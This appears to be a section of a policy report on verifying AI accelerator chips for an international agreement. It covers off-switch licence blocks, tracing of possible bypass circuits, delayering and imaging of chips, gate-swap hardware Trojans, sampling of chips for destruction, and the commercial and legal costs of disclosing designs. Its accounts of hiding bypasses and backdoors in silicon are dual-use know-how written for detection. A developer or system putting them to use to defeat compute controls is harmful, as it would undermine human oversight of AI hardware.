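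A small block with a public specification and few connections is about the easiest kind of circuit to check, because engineers can analyse all of it and both sides can agree beforehand on what it should do. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made this case early for open-source roots of trust, which states could examine without trusting the designer. An outside security firm, NCC Group (2023), reviewed one such block, Caliptra, for Microsoft in August and September 2023. Its 71-page report covers only the block, not an accelerator that contains it.

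Examining only the required feature would also reduce laboratory work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who need results quickly could delayer and scan only certain parts of a chip, such as a known security module. For the example chip, this would reduce each layer's image from 32 trillion pixels to 160 billion.

The chip has to have such a module, though. Several hardware security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues thought chips would be safer if security functions had their own region. In 2025, leading AI chips didn't have a separate security module. Nvidia's used a processor that also had other functions, so inspectors would have had no obvious point at which to stop examining the chip.

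### What a perfect block leaves open

An open-source root of trust that passes every test could still be the decoy that Baker and colleagues warn of, a block with no control over the rest of the chip. Inspectors of the example chip therefore need to establish three claims:

- The security block is present and follows its specification.
- The arithmetic units depend on the block, and stop when it tells them to.
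- Nothing in the chip can do the same work by a route that avoids the block.

Inspectors can confirm that the block is present and correct by examining it alone. To show that the arithmetic units depend on it, they have to examine a little more of the chip, following the stop wire from the block to the circuits it controls. Letting the licence expire and watching the chip stop helps, but it isn't enough, because the developer could have built a second circuit that reads the same licences and makes the real decisions. The chip would then stop even though the block that inspectors had examined did nothing.

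Ruling out a bypass is much harder because the evidence is outside the feature, in the rest of the chip. Since the 1970s, computer security engineers have required three things of any mechanism that controls access: nobody can tamper with it, it is small enough to analyse, and every request goes through it. Even if the mechanism is small and easy to analyse, inspectors must examine the rest of the system to check that every request goes through it.

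Caliptra's documents reflect this division. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* separately sets out requirements for building the block into a larger chip. Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022) reported that the original specification did not cover physical countermeasures.

How closely inspectors must examine a chip depends on the kind of bypass they are looking for. A second set of arithmetic units that ignored the security block would have to be large to be useful, so a low-resolution image of the die would show it. If a developer sells its chips with some arithmetic units switched off, such as a twelfth of them, inspectors also need to know that those units would obey the stop signal. A small circuit that keeps the declared units running despite the stop signal would be harder to find, because it might need only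 a thousand transistors.

### Tracing what can reach the stop signal

BlindMarket's pruning uses a standard tracing method called cone-of-influence analysis. Engineers pick an output and list every signal that feeds into it, then everything that feeds into those signals, until nothing new turns up. Everything on the list is part of the output's cone of influence. *Countering the Path Explosion Problem in the Symbolic Execution of Hardware Designs* (2023) describes a testing program that does this analysis first and then skips every block outside the cone.

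In an invented circuit of 100,000 gates, the run switch starts the multiplier if a job is waiting and the licence is valid.

| Part | What it reads | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Run switch | Licence test, job queue | 10 |
| Licence test | Allowance counter | 50 |
| Allowance counter | Signature checker, operation timer | 400 |
| Signature checker | Licence input | 9,000 |
| Operation timer | Run switch | 40 |
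| Job queue | Job input, operation timer | 1,500 |
| Multiplier | Run switch, data memory | 30,000 |
| Data memory | Multiplier, data input | 50,000 |
| Output formatter | Data memory | 9,000 |

The trace starts at the run switch, which reads the licence test and the job queue. The licence test reads the allowance counter, which reads the signature checker and the operation timer. The timer reads the run switch, which is already on the list, and the other branches end at the chip's inputs. These six parts make up the cone, which has 11,000 gates. No wire from the multiplier, the memory or the formatter leads into it, so the developer could keep 89% of the circuit covered while inspectors studied what controls the switch.

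The trace can include more of the chip than inspectors need to examine. For example, it includes the job queue because the run switch reads it. But if the licence has expired, the switch should stay off whatever the queue contains, so inspectors concerned only with expired licences might be able to leave the queue out.

Suppose the engineers save power by skipping multiplications by zero, and don't want the skipped operations to count against the allowance. The operation timer then needs a wire carrying a signal from the multiplier. That one wire brings the multiplier, and the data memory it reads, into the cone, which grows from 11,000 gates to 91,000.

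Data paths, the circuits that carry and transform numbers, tend to have this effect. The top bit of the product of two 32-bit numbers depends on all 64 input bits. Those bits came from memory, where almost any earlier calculation could have put them, so a few steps back the cone covers most of the chip. A control signal usually depends on only a few stored bits, such as whether a job is waiting.

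Liu and colleagues tested BlindMarket on 13 designs and saw noticeable reductions in 7. A serial transmitter shrank from 1,487 variables to 225. A small circuit that gives competing requests turns stayed at 154, even though it is pure control logic, because it has only one job and every part of it matters. The controller for a password-protected test port shrank only from 2,186 to 2,103. A well-designed security block would probably also shrink very little, so the savings would come from the circuits around it.

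In BlindMarket, inspectors have to trust the developer to trace the cone honestly. If they can see the cone's gates, they can check the trace themselves. Each input to a visible gate should come from another visible gate or from one of the chip's inputs. If an input comes from anywhere else, the trace is incomplete. The check works only if the netlist matches the silicon, and it doesn't cover the power supply or analogue components.

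A complete trace back from the run switch shows what can turn the switch on, but it doesn't rule out a bypass that lets the multiplier work with the switch off. To check for one, inspectors would have to trace back from the multiplier, whose cone also contains 91,000 gates. Neither trace would reach the output formatter, where the developer might have hidden a second multiplier. Inspectors could find it only by tracing back from the chip's outputs, whose cone is the whole circuit.

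### One block or ten thousand

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the feature across the chip in many small licence-checking blocks. Each block would perform a simple but essential task, such as part of an addition or sending data left or right. It would have an allowance of operations that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls with each operation. At zero, the block would stop doing its task, and the chip's results would be wrong. Ten thousand of these blocks would together be no larger than the example chip's single block.

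This makes decoys much less plausible, because the chip can't calculate properly without the blocks. It also makes the feature harder to defeat after manufacture, because an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

The advantage is greatest against thieves and smugglers. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has about $1 billion to spend, not with a government that helped design the chip. If the developer wrote a backdoor into the block's design, all 10,000 copies would have it. Petrie suggests mixing several designs that rely on different kinds of cryptography, or on none, so that one weakness could not unlock the whole chip. Each extra design would give inspectors another circuit to analyse.

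Spreading the blocks out also exposes more of the chip, because it means auditing the entire accelerator. A user might find calculations that pass through no block, so Petrie would audit the physical layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path for computing or moving data.

Even a more limited inspection would reveal much of the chip if the feature were split into many small blocks. Suppose inspectors had to see everything within 100 micrometres of the feature. If it were a single block 2 millimetres wide, they would see 4.8 square millimetres, including the block itself, or 0.6% of the chip. Each of Petrie's blocks would be only about 20 micrometres wide, but with 10,000 of them, inspectors would see 484 square millimetres, or 60% of the chip.

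Inspectors would have less to examine if the blocks all sat in the 144 identical arithmetic units. They could study one unit, with its 70 or so blocks, and have a machine confirm that the other 143 matched. But the developer would still have to disclose a whole arithmetic unit.

Petrie's main design limits the disclosure in two ways. The blocks contain no secret keys, so inspectors could examine every transistor in them. The circuits that deliver licences to the blocks don't have to be trustworthy, because each block checks the licence's signature itself.

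Ansari compares the proposal with flexHEG's single enclosed processor. The distributed blocks are redundant, but they have no common boundary that engineers could seal against tampering. The enclosed processor is easier to protect but is a single point of failure. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough with added defences against power measurements and deliberately induced errors. Even with three times as many, the blocks would take up only 1.5% of the chip. Both designs need more research, but Ansari favours the enclosed processor for international verification. The enclosed processor also suits a developer that wants to keep inspectors away from its arithmetic units.

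### When the whole chip is in question

Managed access works worst if inspectors have to examine the whole chip. It appealed to the developer because 95% of the layout might stay masked, but a bypass of the required feature could be anywhere under the mask. Petrie's blocks would leave very little of the layout to mask. Designing the chip for inspection would help, but the developer has to plan for this before the chip is made.

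Commitments have a similar weakness, since the developer discloses every tile it opens for checking. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this disclosure but are currently far too slow to cover what an entire accelerator does. Proving that a trace is complete might be much easier, because the proof would concern only which gates connect to which, not what they compute. Neither BlindMarket nor the system built by Shen and colleagues includes such a proof.

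Trusted inspectors can examine the whole chip, given enough time. They could also run the trace on the full netlist, so the developer could not leave anything out, and then release only the cone to the rival state's engineers. The engineers would see the circuits that control the stop signal and would have to rely on the inspectors only for the rest of the chip.

A machine behind an information barrier could do the same. A program that follows wires backwards from the stop signal is short enough for both sides to read. At a million gates a second, it would process the example chip's 20 billion in under six hours. Finding an undeclared circuit that does arithmetic would be harder, because the program would have to identify what unlabelled gates do.

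Opening one block of the die to inspectors does not by itself rule out a bypass in the closed part. If the feature sits outside the accelerator and all data has to pass through it, inspectors can check the accelerator's external connections instead, though these measurements are less direct. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think such external measures might verify even chips with no built-in security, but they leave open whether the measures would cover every case. Where doubts remained, they would have the chips switched off and have inspectors confirm that the chips stayed off.

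## Whether a finished chip can be matched to a committed design

Most of the methods give inspectors evidence about a design file, regardless of how much of the chip they want to examine. That evidence is of little use if the factory made a different circuit.

Researchers disagree about how close anyone is to solving this problem. Flashbots thinks a verifiable supply chain is within reach. Bellemare lists "proof of fabrication" as an open research challenge. In *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) write that nobody can properly verify chips made with current processes.

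Inspectors have to confirm that the silicon matches the declared layout and that the layout matches the declared netlist. Microscope images can confirm only the first match. If the developer committed to a netlist that omits a circuit hidden in the layout, the images would still match the layout.

### From the silicon to the layout

To check the first link, a laboratory dissolves or mills away the chip's packaging. Technicians often cut through one chip to see how thick each layer is. They then remove the layers of another by polishing it, etching it with chemicals or bombarding it with ions. They have to keep the surface flat and stop before damaging the next layer. An electron microscope photographs each layer in small overlapping tiles, and software joins the tiles, lines up the layers and compares the result with the layout file.

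The printed shapes never match the drawn ones exactly, because corners come out rounded and wires vary in width. The program therefore has to check that the same parts are present and connected, rather than compare every pixel. Karadağ and colleagues describe how errors in one step carry over to the next. Dust can hide part of a circuit, and polishing too far permanently removes part of a layer, so perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

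In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres down to 28, with smaller numbers denoting newer processes and smaller transistors. Moos had designed the chips and still had the design files. The team could not build a backdoor into a finished chip, so Moos altered the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023).

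Each file contained ten changes. In four places, it showed a blank filler where the chip had a working gate, as if the factory had added the gate. In the other six, it showed a different gate of the same size, as if the factory had swapped one gate for another. The examiners did not know exactly what to look for or where. They milled and etched away the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, which contains the gates.

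| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and fillers | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area in square millimetres | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The examiners found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all swapped gates on the 28-nanometre chip. They also raised 517 false alarms, or one for every 6,600 gates and fillers, and dust or debris caused 161 of these. The team expected a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips to improve the results.

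For each gate, the program needed only its position, its outline and a label for its type from the design. The design files that the team published as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (2022) contain nothing more. Their labels are anonymous, so they show which gates are of the same type but not what that type does. The program took its reference picture of each type from the microscope images, so it needed neither the wiring nor the foundry's drawings of its gates.

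This would suit a secretive developer, but it limits what the comparison can show. The images do not include the upper wiring layers, so a factory could cut the example chip's stop wire there without the examiners noticing. To detect the cut, inspectors would have to image those layers and compare them with a full layout. The program also can't detect false labels, because it only compares gates that have the same label. Someone would have to work out what each type of gate does, though a foundry's library typically has only hundreds of types.

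The test chips were also much smaller than the 800-square-millimetre accelerator. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need 3.4 years to photograph the accelerator's lowest layer, or six days for the security block alone. At the same false-alarm rate, checking the accelerator's 20 billion gates would produce about 5 million false alarms.

Still, this method is far better than random openings or coarse X-rays at finding a thousand-transistor backdoor added at the factory. Such a backdoor would need about 250 gates, and the examiners found every gate on the chip that was missing from the files.

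### Gates that look the same

An attacker might need to swap only a few gates. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of the vias, the vertical metal connections, in each gate. They combined up to 50 examples of each gate type to remove noise. Their method found all 24 swapped gates, including the three the first team had missed. It reduced false alarms about swapped gates from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but increased them from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because the program mistook bright spots for vias.

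They also found gates that do different things but have identical via patterns. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had some that were nearly identical. Most of the pairs are opposites, such as a gate that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. A sharper image of the vias would not distinguish the gates in an identical pair.

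Dorschel and colleagues then prepared a layout of Ibex, an open-source processor, and swapped two gates in the 28-nanometre version without moving any wires. The change would make the processor give every program full privileges. They did not manufacture the chip. On the example accelerator, a similar swap might make an expired licence look valid. Inspectors would discover that as soon as they let a licence expire, and Dorschel and colleagues think a backdoor that waits for a trigger would need many more swaps.

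Engineers can remedy this by designing the chip without the gates that look alike, so that any of them in the finished chip would stand out. For the 28-nanometre Ibex, leaving out nine types of gate increased the area by only 0.013% and the power use by only 0.022%. An agreement could require every developer to do this.

However, Dorschel and colleagues assumed the attacker could only swap gates from the existing library. A state that controlled the foundry could create new look-alike gates, or change only the doping of some transistors. Special microscope techniques can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that using them across a whole die would be costly and difficult.

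### Newer processes and X-rays

Leading AI chips use processes several generations newer than 28 nanometres. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on reverse engineering chips at 22 nanometres or below, and none on the type of transistor that manufacturers introduced around 2022. Dorschel and colleagues predict that gates will become even harder to tell apart as they shrink.

Published research probably understates what governments and specialist companies can do. Baker and colleagues note that the industry already delayers chips to investigate failures and to support lawsuits over intellectual property. But a secret technique would have limited use in a joint inspection because the other side could not check how it worked.

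X-rays could in principle reveal a circuit without destroying it. In *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, Aidukas and colleagues (2024) imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres, which is sharp enough to show individual transistors. The X-rays came from a particle accelerator, and the sample was a fragment of an AMD processor less than 5 micrometres across, according to eeNews Europe's *4nm 3d chip x ray sets world record*.

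Collecting data on the fragment took 40 hours. The example chip has room for about 40 million fragments of that size, so imaging the whole chip at the same rate would take around 180,000 years. Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that a better beam could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, but the whole chip would still take about 4,600 years.

Smaller machines are improving too, but only for older chips. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in ten hours with a laboratory device at NIST, the US standards agency. They think two hours would have been enough. At that rate, a hundred of these machines could image a 30-square-millimetre security chip in about ten weeks. However, they had to thin the sample to a few micrometres first,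 and they write that the industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres in its own laboratories.

Infrared light is much easier to use. It passes through silicon, so a camera can photograph a chip from behind if its back is exposed. Flashbots explains that the picture shows where there are no transistors, but not what the gates do or how the wires connect them. Inspectors might use the picture to set an upper bound on how much undeclared circuitry could fit in part of a chip. This would be a weak check, but they could apply it to chips that will stay in use.

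### From the layout to the netlist

Once inspectors have confirmed that the silicon matches the layout file, they can work from the file, which has no dust or missing pieces. In circuit extraction, a program recognises the gates in the layout, follows the wires between them and writes out a netlist. It then checks whether the declared netlist connects the same gates in the same way. Developers routinely run these steps before sending a layout to the foundry, because a mistake could ruin a very expensive set of masks.

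Checking a chip against a declared layout is much easier than reverse engineering an unknown chip, because inspectors already know what each image should show. Software that works from images alone has to identify every wire, and one mistake can add a short circuit to the netlist that isn't in the chip. Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will always have to correct some of these errors.

Extraction also has to detect added analogue components. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a backdoor around a tiny capacitor, which charges when a chosen wire switches often enough and then triggers the attack. So the inspectors' program should account for every component in the layout, not just the gates.

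The alternative to extraction is to rerun the design software on the hardware description and check whether it produces the same layout. If the two layout files were identical, their hashes would match and the inspectors would not have to recognise any shapes. But Baker and colleagues warn that results can vary between runs, because the software's makers designed it for speed. Two runs could put the same gates in different places and both produce correct layouts.

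A design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, which would be affordable. A two-week run on 50,000 cores at 5 cents per core per hour would cost $840,000. Putting a cluster of that size behind an information barrier would be harder. Inspectors would also have to repeat every manual change that engineers had made to the layout.

Extraction looks like the better method for a whole accelerator. If the design software had inserted a backdoor, running it again would probably insert the same one, but a different company's extraction program could expose it. Rerunning the software is more practical for a small open block, whose designers could plan for repeatable results from the start.

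Flashbots suggests two ways to establish both links while keeping the layout secret. The foundry could show the layout to a few chosen reviewers, or someone could produce a zero-knowledge proof. Only a few chips would need either method, because inspectors could compare other chips with the approved images. But Flashbots doubts that a foundry that keeps its layouts secret would let anyone publish images that provably resemble them.

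### How many chips to destroy

Delayering destroys a chip, so inspectors can learn about the circuits in working data-centre chips only by sampling. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in every thousand. If a batch contains 1,000 altered devices, each has a 99.9% chance of not being selected, so the chance that inspectors select none of them is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. That gives inspectors a 63% chance of selecting at least one. The chance would be 10% with 100 altered devices and 95% with 3,000.

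These figures assume the tests recognise every altered device. Aarne and Petrie suggest imaging only some of the sample to save money, but a dormant backdoor would probably pass every test except imaging. If inspectors imaged a tenth of the sample, their chance of catching at least one of the 1,000 altered devices would fall to just under 10%. If they imaged the whole sample but failed to recognise half of the altered devices, the chance would be 39%.

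A sample of one in a thousand from 4 million accelerators would be 4,000 chips, worth $120 million at $30,000 each. Inspectors could reduce the loss by choosing chips that the developer can't sell because of manufacturing faults, since these come from the same masks as the sellable ones.

The masks also make it hard to alter individual chips. Someone might edit a few with an ion beam, but altering more would require a second set of masks. The factory would normally use these to print the altered circuit across whole wafers, the silicon discs that each hold about 60 chips of this size. Inspectors could therefore choose wafers at random and treat a few chips from each as representative of the rest.

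The sample has to represent the chips that end up in data centres. A cheating state would want altered chips for itself, so Aarne and Petrie propose assigning finished devices to customers at random. Inspectors could also take later samples from data centres, in case someone replaced the chips after delivery. Even then, inspectors would learn nothing about the keys and settings in the chips they didn't sample.

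Flashbots points out that once a chip has been destroyed, nothing would connect the microscope images to it, so a dishonest laboratory could frame a manufacturer. Both sides should therefore watch the laboratory's work and keep another chip from each wafer under joint seal.

### The whole procedure on the example chip

Before the foundry makes masks for the 800-square-millimetre accelerator, the developer commits to the layout, netlist and hardware description. The foundry commits to its gate library. After production, the two sides choose 59 wafers at random and take three chips from each. If 5% of wafers are altered, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

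The chips go into the sealed laboratory described earlier. Before comparing them with the layout, the machine there checks that the developer's files match the commitments and that the layout matches the netlist. After a green light, any proof the developer has given about the committed netlist also applies to the chips.

Taking three chips from each wafer would help rule out false alarms, because dust rarely lands in the same place on two chips. If false alarms occurred at random and as often as in the 28-nanometre test, two chips would share about 1,200 of them, and all three would probably share none. A change in the masks would show up on all three chips, so the machine could ignore any difference that did not. It could still confuse two gates that always look alike.

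| Step | What each side learns | What each side must trust | Has anyone demonstrated it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment before manufacture | Inspectors receive short hashes and the developer learns nothing about the later sample | Both rely on the hash function | Yes for ordinary files, but apparently not for a chip inspection |
| Random selection | Both learn which chips the machine will examine | Inspectors need a complete list of wafers and proof that nobody swapped the chips on the way | Yes as a method, but not under a chip treaty |
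| Delayering and imaging | Neither sees the images | Both rely on the microscope, and the developer on the shielding around it | On small chips in open laboratories, but **not** on a whole leading accelerator in published research or behind a barrier |
| Comparison with the layout | Neither sees the differences | Inspectors rely on the program to find changes, and the developer on it to erase the data | For gates on small chips, but **not** for a complete hidden layout |
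| Comparison of layout and netlist | Neither sees the extracted circuit | Both rely on the extraction program, and inspectors on an honest gate library | Developers do it with their own files, but **nobody** appears to have done it for a rival state |
| One-bit result | Both learn whether everything matched | Both rely on the machine to report the result correctly | For plutonium, but **not** for chips |

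Imaging would take the most time. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, photographing 20 layers of all 177 chips would take one microscope about 12,000 years. If the inspectors imaged three chips completely and only the security block on the others, it would take about 265 years, or just over a year with 250 microscopes. Chips made with a finer process would need sharper images, which take longer.

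Baker and colleagues suggest stripping separate copies of a chip down to different layers and scanning them in parallel. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total microscope time. They also suggest using microscopes with many electron beams, and note that some mask-making machines already have 260,000 beams.

A separate security chip would be much closer to what researchers have done. Caliptra's gate count is roughly equal to the number of gates and fillers in Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometre chip. At the speed of their 90-nanometre test, one microscope could photograph one layer of the 30-square-millimetre security chip discussed earlier in about 20 days.

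## How much harm disclosure of a design would do

If inspectors could look at the layout, they could compare it with the chips in an ordinary laboratory. The sealed room, the shielded computers and the one-bit answer are there mainly to keep the design secret, so their value depends on how much harm a leak would do.

### What a competitor could do with the files

A design leak would mostly save a competitor time and money. International Business Strategies, a consulting firm, has estimated that designing a 5-nanometre chip costs about $540 million. A company with the hardware description could skip much of that work and still choose its own factory. Software can convert a netlist to another factory's gates, though the result would be hard to modify. A layout suits only one manufacturing process, and the factory that runs that process might recognise another customer's chip.

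For a Chinese competitor, manufacturing may be a bigger obstacle than design. US export controls restrict its access to the best foreign foundries, and a stolen design would not give Chinese factories more capacity. It could still help them make better chips with the capacity they have.

In January 2026, a San Francisco court tried Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who had copied documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while setting up a company in China. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer that had taken Google over ten years to build. The defence replied that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Both statements could be true, because the prosecutors were describing how much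 work the files could save, which doesn't measure what Google lost.

### Contracts and trade-secret law

A leak could reduce the income of the companies that license circuit blocks to the developer. According to Liu and colleagues, these companies earn most of their income from licences and a fee for each chip that contains the block. A competitor that copied a leaked block would pay neither. If the developer showed inspectors a licensed block or the foundry's confidential data without permission, the licensor or the foundry could sue it for breach of contract.

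A developer might also worry about losing trade secret protection, because a court could later count an inspection as a failure to keep the design secret. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. World Trade Organization rules require members, including China, to apply a similar test.

Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already revealed some of the information. But the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists Google's guards, badge-controlled floors, file-transfer logs and secrecy agreements. The jury convicted Ding on all seven counts of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially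 overturned* (2026) reported that the judge upheld those counts in August but threw out seven counts of economic espionage. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The verdict doesn't mean every document was a trade secret. But if wide access inside Google did not destroy trade secret protection, a confidential review by ten inspectors probably wouldn't either. The inspectors would have to sign enforceable secrecy agreements, and any diplomatic immunity would make enforcement harder. If an inspector published the design, it would no longer be a trade secret, however careful the developer had been.

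### Export rules

Governments may also have reasons to object to disclosure. The US Export Administration Regulations control both advanced AI chips and the technology for developing and producing them. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export, even in a reading room in California. An American developer would therefore need a licence before a Chinese inspector could study its layout. Permission to sell the chip in China would not be enough, because the only technical information it normally covers is what customers need to install, run and repair the chip.

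China may soon have a similar rule. In July 2026 its commerce ministry was consulting companies about controls on chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). On 16 October it published a draft that would restrict exports of the technology for designing 2.5D and 3D AI chips, as reported in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A 2.5D design places several dies side by side on a shared base, and a 3D design stacks them. Most leading accelerators use one or both.

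The draft would revise an existing list. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, explains that prohibited technologies may not leave China under any circumstances, while restricted ones go through a government review. Chip design would be restricted, so China could approve an inspection without changing the list. The ministry was still inviting comments on the draft in October.

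These rules would affect some inspection methods much more than others. Under the American regulations, an inspection releases technology only if it reveals that technology to a foreign person, so an inspection that showed only a green light or a hash probably would not need a licence. Both the American rules and the Chinese draft exempt public information, so a developer that published its verification feature would avoid the problem in both countries, at least for that feature.

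The Chinese draft also exempts access to AI models through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Such access gives customers a model's answers but not the model. An information barrier would similarly give inspectors the result of a check but not the chip design, although the exemption doesn't mention chips.

Export rules should be easier to overcome than private contracts, since the states that sign the treaty can change the rules. American regulations already contain a licence exception for items sent to the IAEA and the OPCW for official inspection work. An AI treaty would need its own exception that covers design files as well as inspectors' equipment.

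### Attacks on chips in use

Knowing how a circuit works can also help someone attack it. In 2007 and 2008, researchers photographed the layers of the Mifare Classic, a chip used in transit and door cards, and worked out its secret encryption method. Other researchers soon cloned the cards. The maker, NXP, could not fix the cards already in use.

An accelerator could have the same problem. Manufacturers often store the first program a chip runs in permanent memory, and Baker and colleagues point out that this can leave flaws nobody can patch, as happened with Apple's chips. An inspector who found such a flaw might tell an intelligence agency instead of the developer. The developer might never find out, and the affected chips could be running in military data centres.

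Inspectors would help the developer if they honestly reported the flaws they found. Baker and colleagues suggest that greater confidence in a product's security could partly compensate the developer for disclosing its design. This benefit can be real, since the Banbury reviewers did find flaws in Huawei's products. An agreement could require inspectors to report every flaw to the developer, but nobody could be sure that they had.

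### What a purchased chip already reveals

Once a developer sells a chip, its competitors can take it apart. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects chip layouts for ten years, but it allows anyone to reproduce a layout to analyse it and to use what they learn in their own original layout. American trade-secret law also treats reverse engineering as a fair way to discover a secret. Neither law allows a competitor to sell a straight copy of a protected layout or would excuse an inspector who broke a promise of confidentiality.

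Companies such as Canada's TechInsights take chips apart for a living. In October 2025 China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sanctions slew of US defence firms*. Organisations and individuals in China may no longer deal with it or give it sensitive information, but TechInsights can still examine any Chinese chip it buys elsewhere.

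Copying a whole accelerator this way would be slow and expensive. At the speed of Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometre test, photographing all 20 layers of the example chip would take 68 years of microscope time. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost about $60 million. If a newer process needed pixels a third as wide, it would need nine times as many, and the cost would rise to about $540 million. That is as much as the estimate for designing a 5-nanometre chip, and the competitor would still have to turn the pictures into a working circuit.

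| What the competitor has | Work needed to get the complete circuit | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A purchased chip | Hundreds of years of microscope time, then circuit extraction and correction of errors | Signal names, comments and the developer's tests |
| The layout | Circuit extraction with design software and the foundry's gate library | Signal names, comments and the developer's tests |
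| The netlist | None | Comments, most signal names and the physical arrangement |
| The hardware description | A run of the design software | The physical arrangement |

A competitor that only wants ideas doesn't need the complete circuit. If the accelerator's 144 identical arithmetic units take up half its area, each would cover 2.8 square millimetres. Even with the finer pixels, a competitor with ten microscopes could photograph one unit in about eleven weeks for about $2 million, which any large chip company could afford.

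So for a chip on open sale, letting an inspector see the general arrangement of a unit probably does little extra harm. Handing over a complete, clean file does far more harm, because it removes most of the cost of copying. The difference is smaller for a chip that competitors can't buy, because even a brief look at its layout could reveal something new. Google, for example, has long rented out access to its AI chips, called TPUs, while keeping most of them in its own data centres.

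### Has the information already been stolen?

Baker and colleagues also argue that deliberately disclosing leading AI chip designs may do less harm because much of this information has reportedly been stolen already. They cite a 2022 news story in The Verge about Nvidia and a 2024 one in Tom's Hardware about Google.

The hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data, including schematics and firmware, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia confirms data was stolen in hack*. The first 19 gigabytes the group published included source code and data on Nvidia's drivers, the software that lets a computer use the chips. IndustryWeek reported that the group also claimed to have released confidential data on Falcon, a processor in Nvidia's products. Nvidia confirmed the theft of employee credentials and "some" proprietary information, but VentureBeat's *Nvidia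 admits data leak, doesn’t say if it hacked back* noted that the company gave no further details. None of these accounts confirms that the hackers had the netlist or layout of an AI chip.

In the Google case, the files Ding stole did describe AI chips. The indictment lists instruction sets, internal specifications and "implementation level details" of the TPU's four main components, along with documents on its design and performance. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than two thousand pages. A competitor could learn a great deal from these documents about how a TPU works, but the indictment's description of them mentions no netlist or layout. Ding copied the text into a note-taking app and saved it as PDFs, which would be impractical for a layout with billions of shapes.

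It is also unclear whether any competitor received the files. The judge found no indication that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). A theft reduces the harm of an inspection only if the inspectors' side already has the same information about the same chip. Neither Ding's case nor the public record of the Nvidia break-in shows that it does.

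A theft from AMD, which Baker and colleagues do not cite, is closer to the case they have in mind. In 2020 someone posted stolen files for AMD graphics chips online, reportedly including hardware descriptions. AMD said the files were not core to the competitiveness or security of its products. The company had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but nobody appears to have produced a competing chip based on the files.

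Successful espionage usually stays secret, so governments may hold far more chip designs than the public knows. Baker and colleagues could therefore be right, but their two sources show only that thieves took valuable information from two leading companies. A developer would have good reason to reject their claim as a reason to hand over a layout.

### How quickly the secrets lose value

Nvidia has aimed since 2024 to release new AI chips every year, but designing one takes several years. A competitor that saw a chip's design on the day the chip went on sale, and then began designing its own chip, might not finish until the developer was already selling the second or third successor.

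Developers reuse much of their work, though, so an old design reveals part of the new one. Waiting three years before disclosure would remove about 88% of the harm if the value of the secrets halved every year, but only about 40% if it halved every four years. Licensed blocks and foundry data may lose value even more slowly. Information that helps an attacker stays useful for as long as the chips are running.

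The developer could commit to the whole design before manufacture, let inspectors examine the verification feature immediately, and disclose the rest four years later. Based on Aarne and Petrie's estimate, the chip would probably be near the end of its usefulness for advanced AI development by then. The developer would know from the start that inspectors would eventually read everything.

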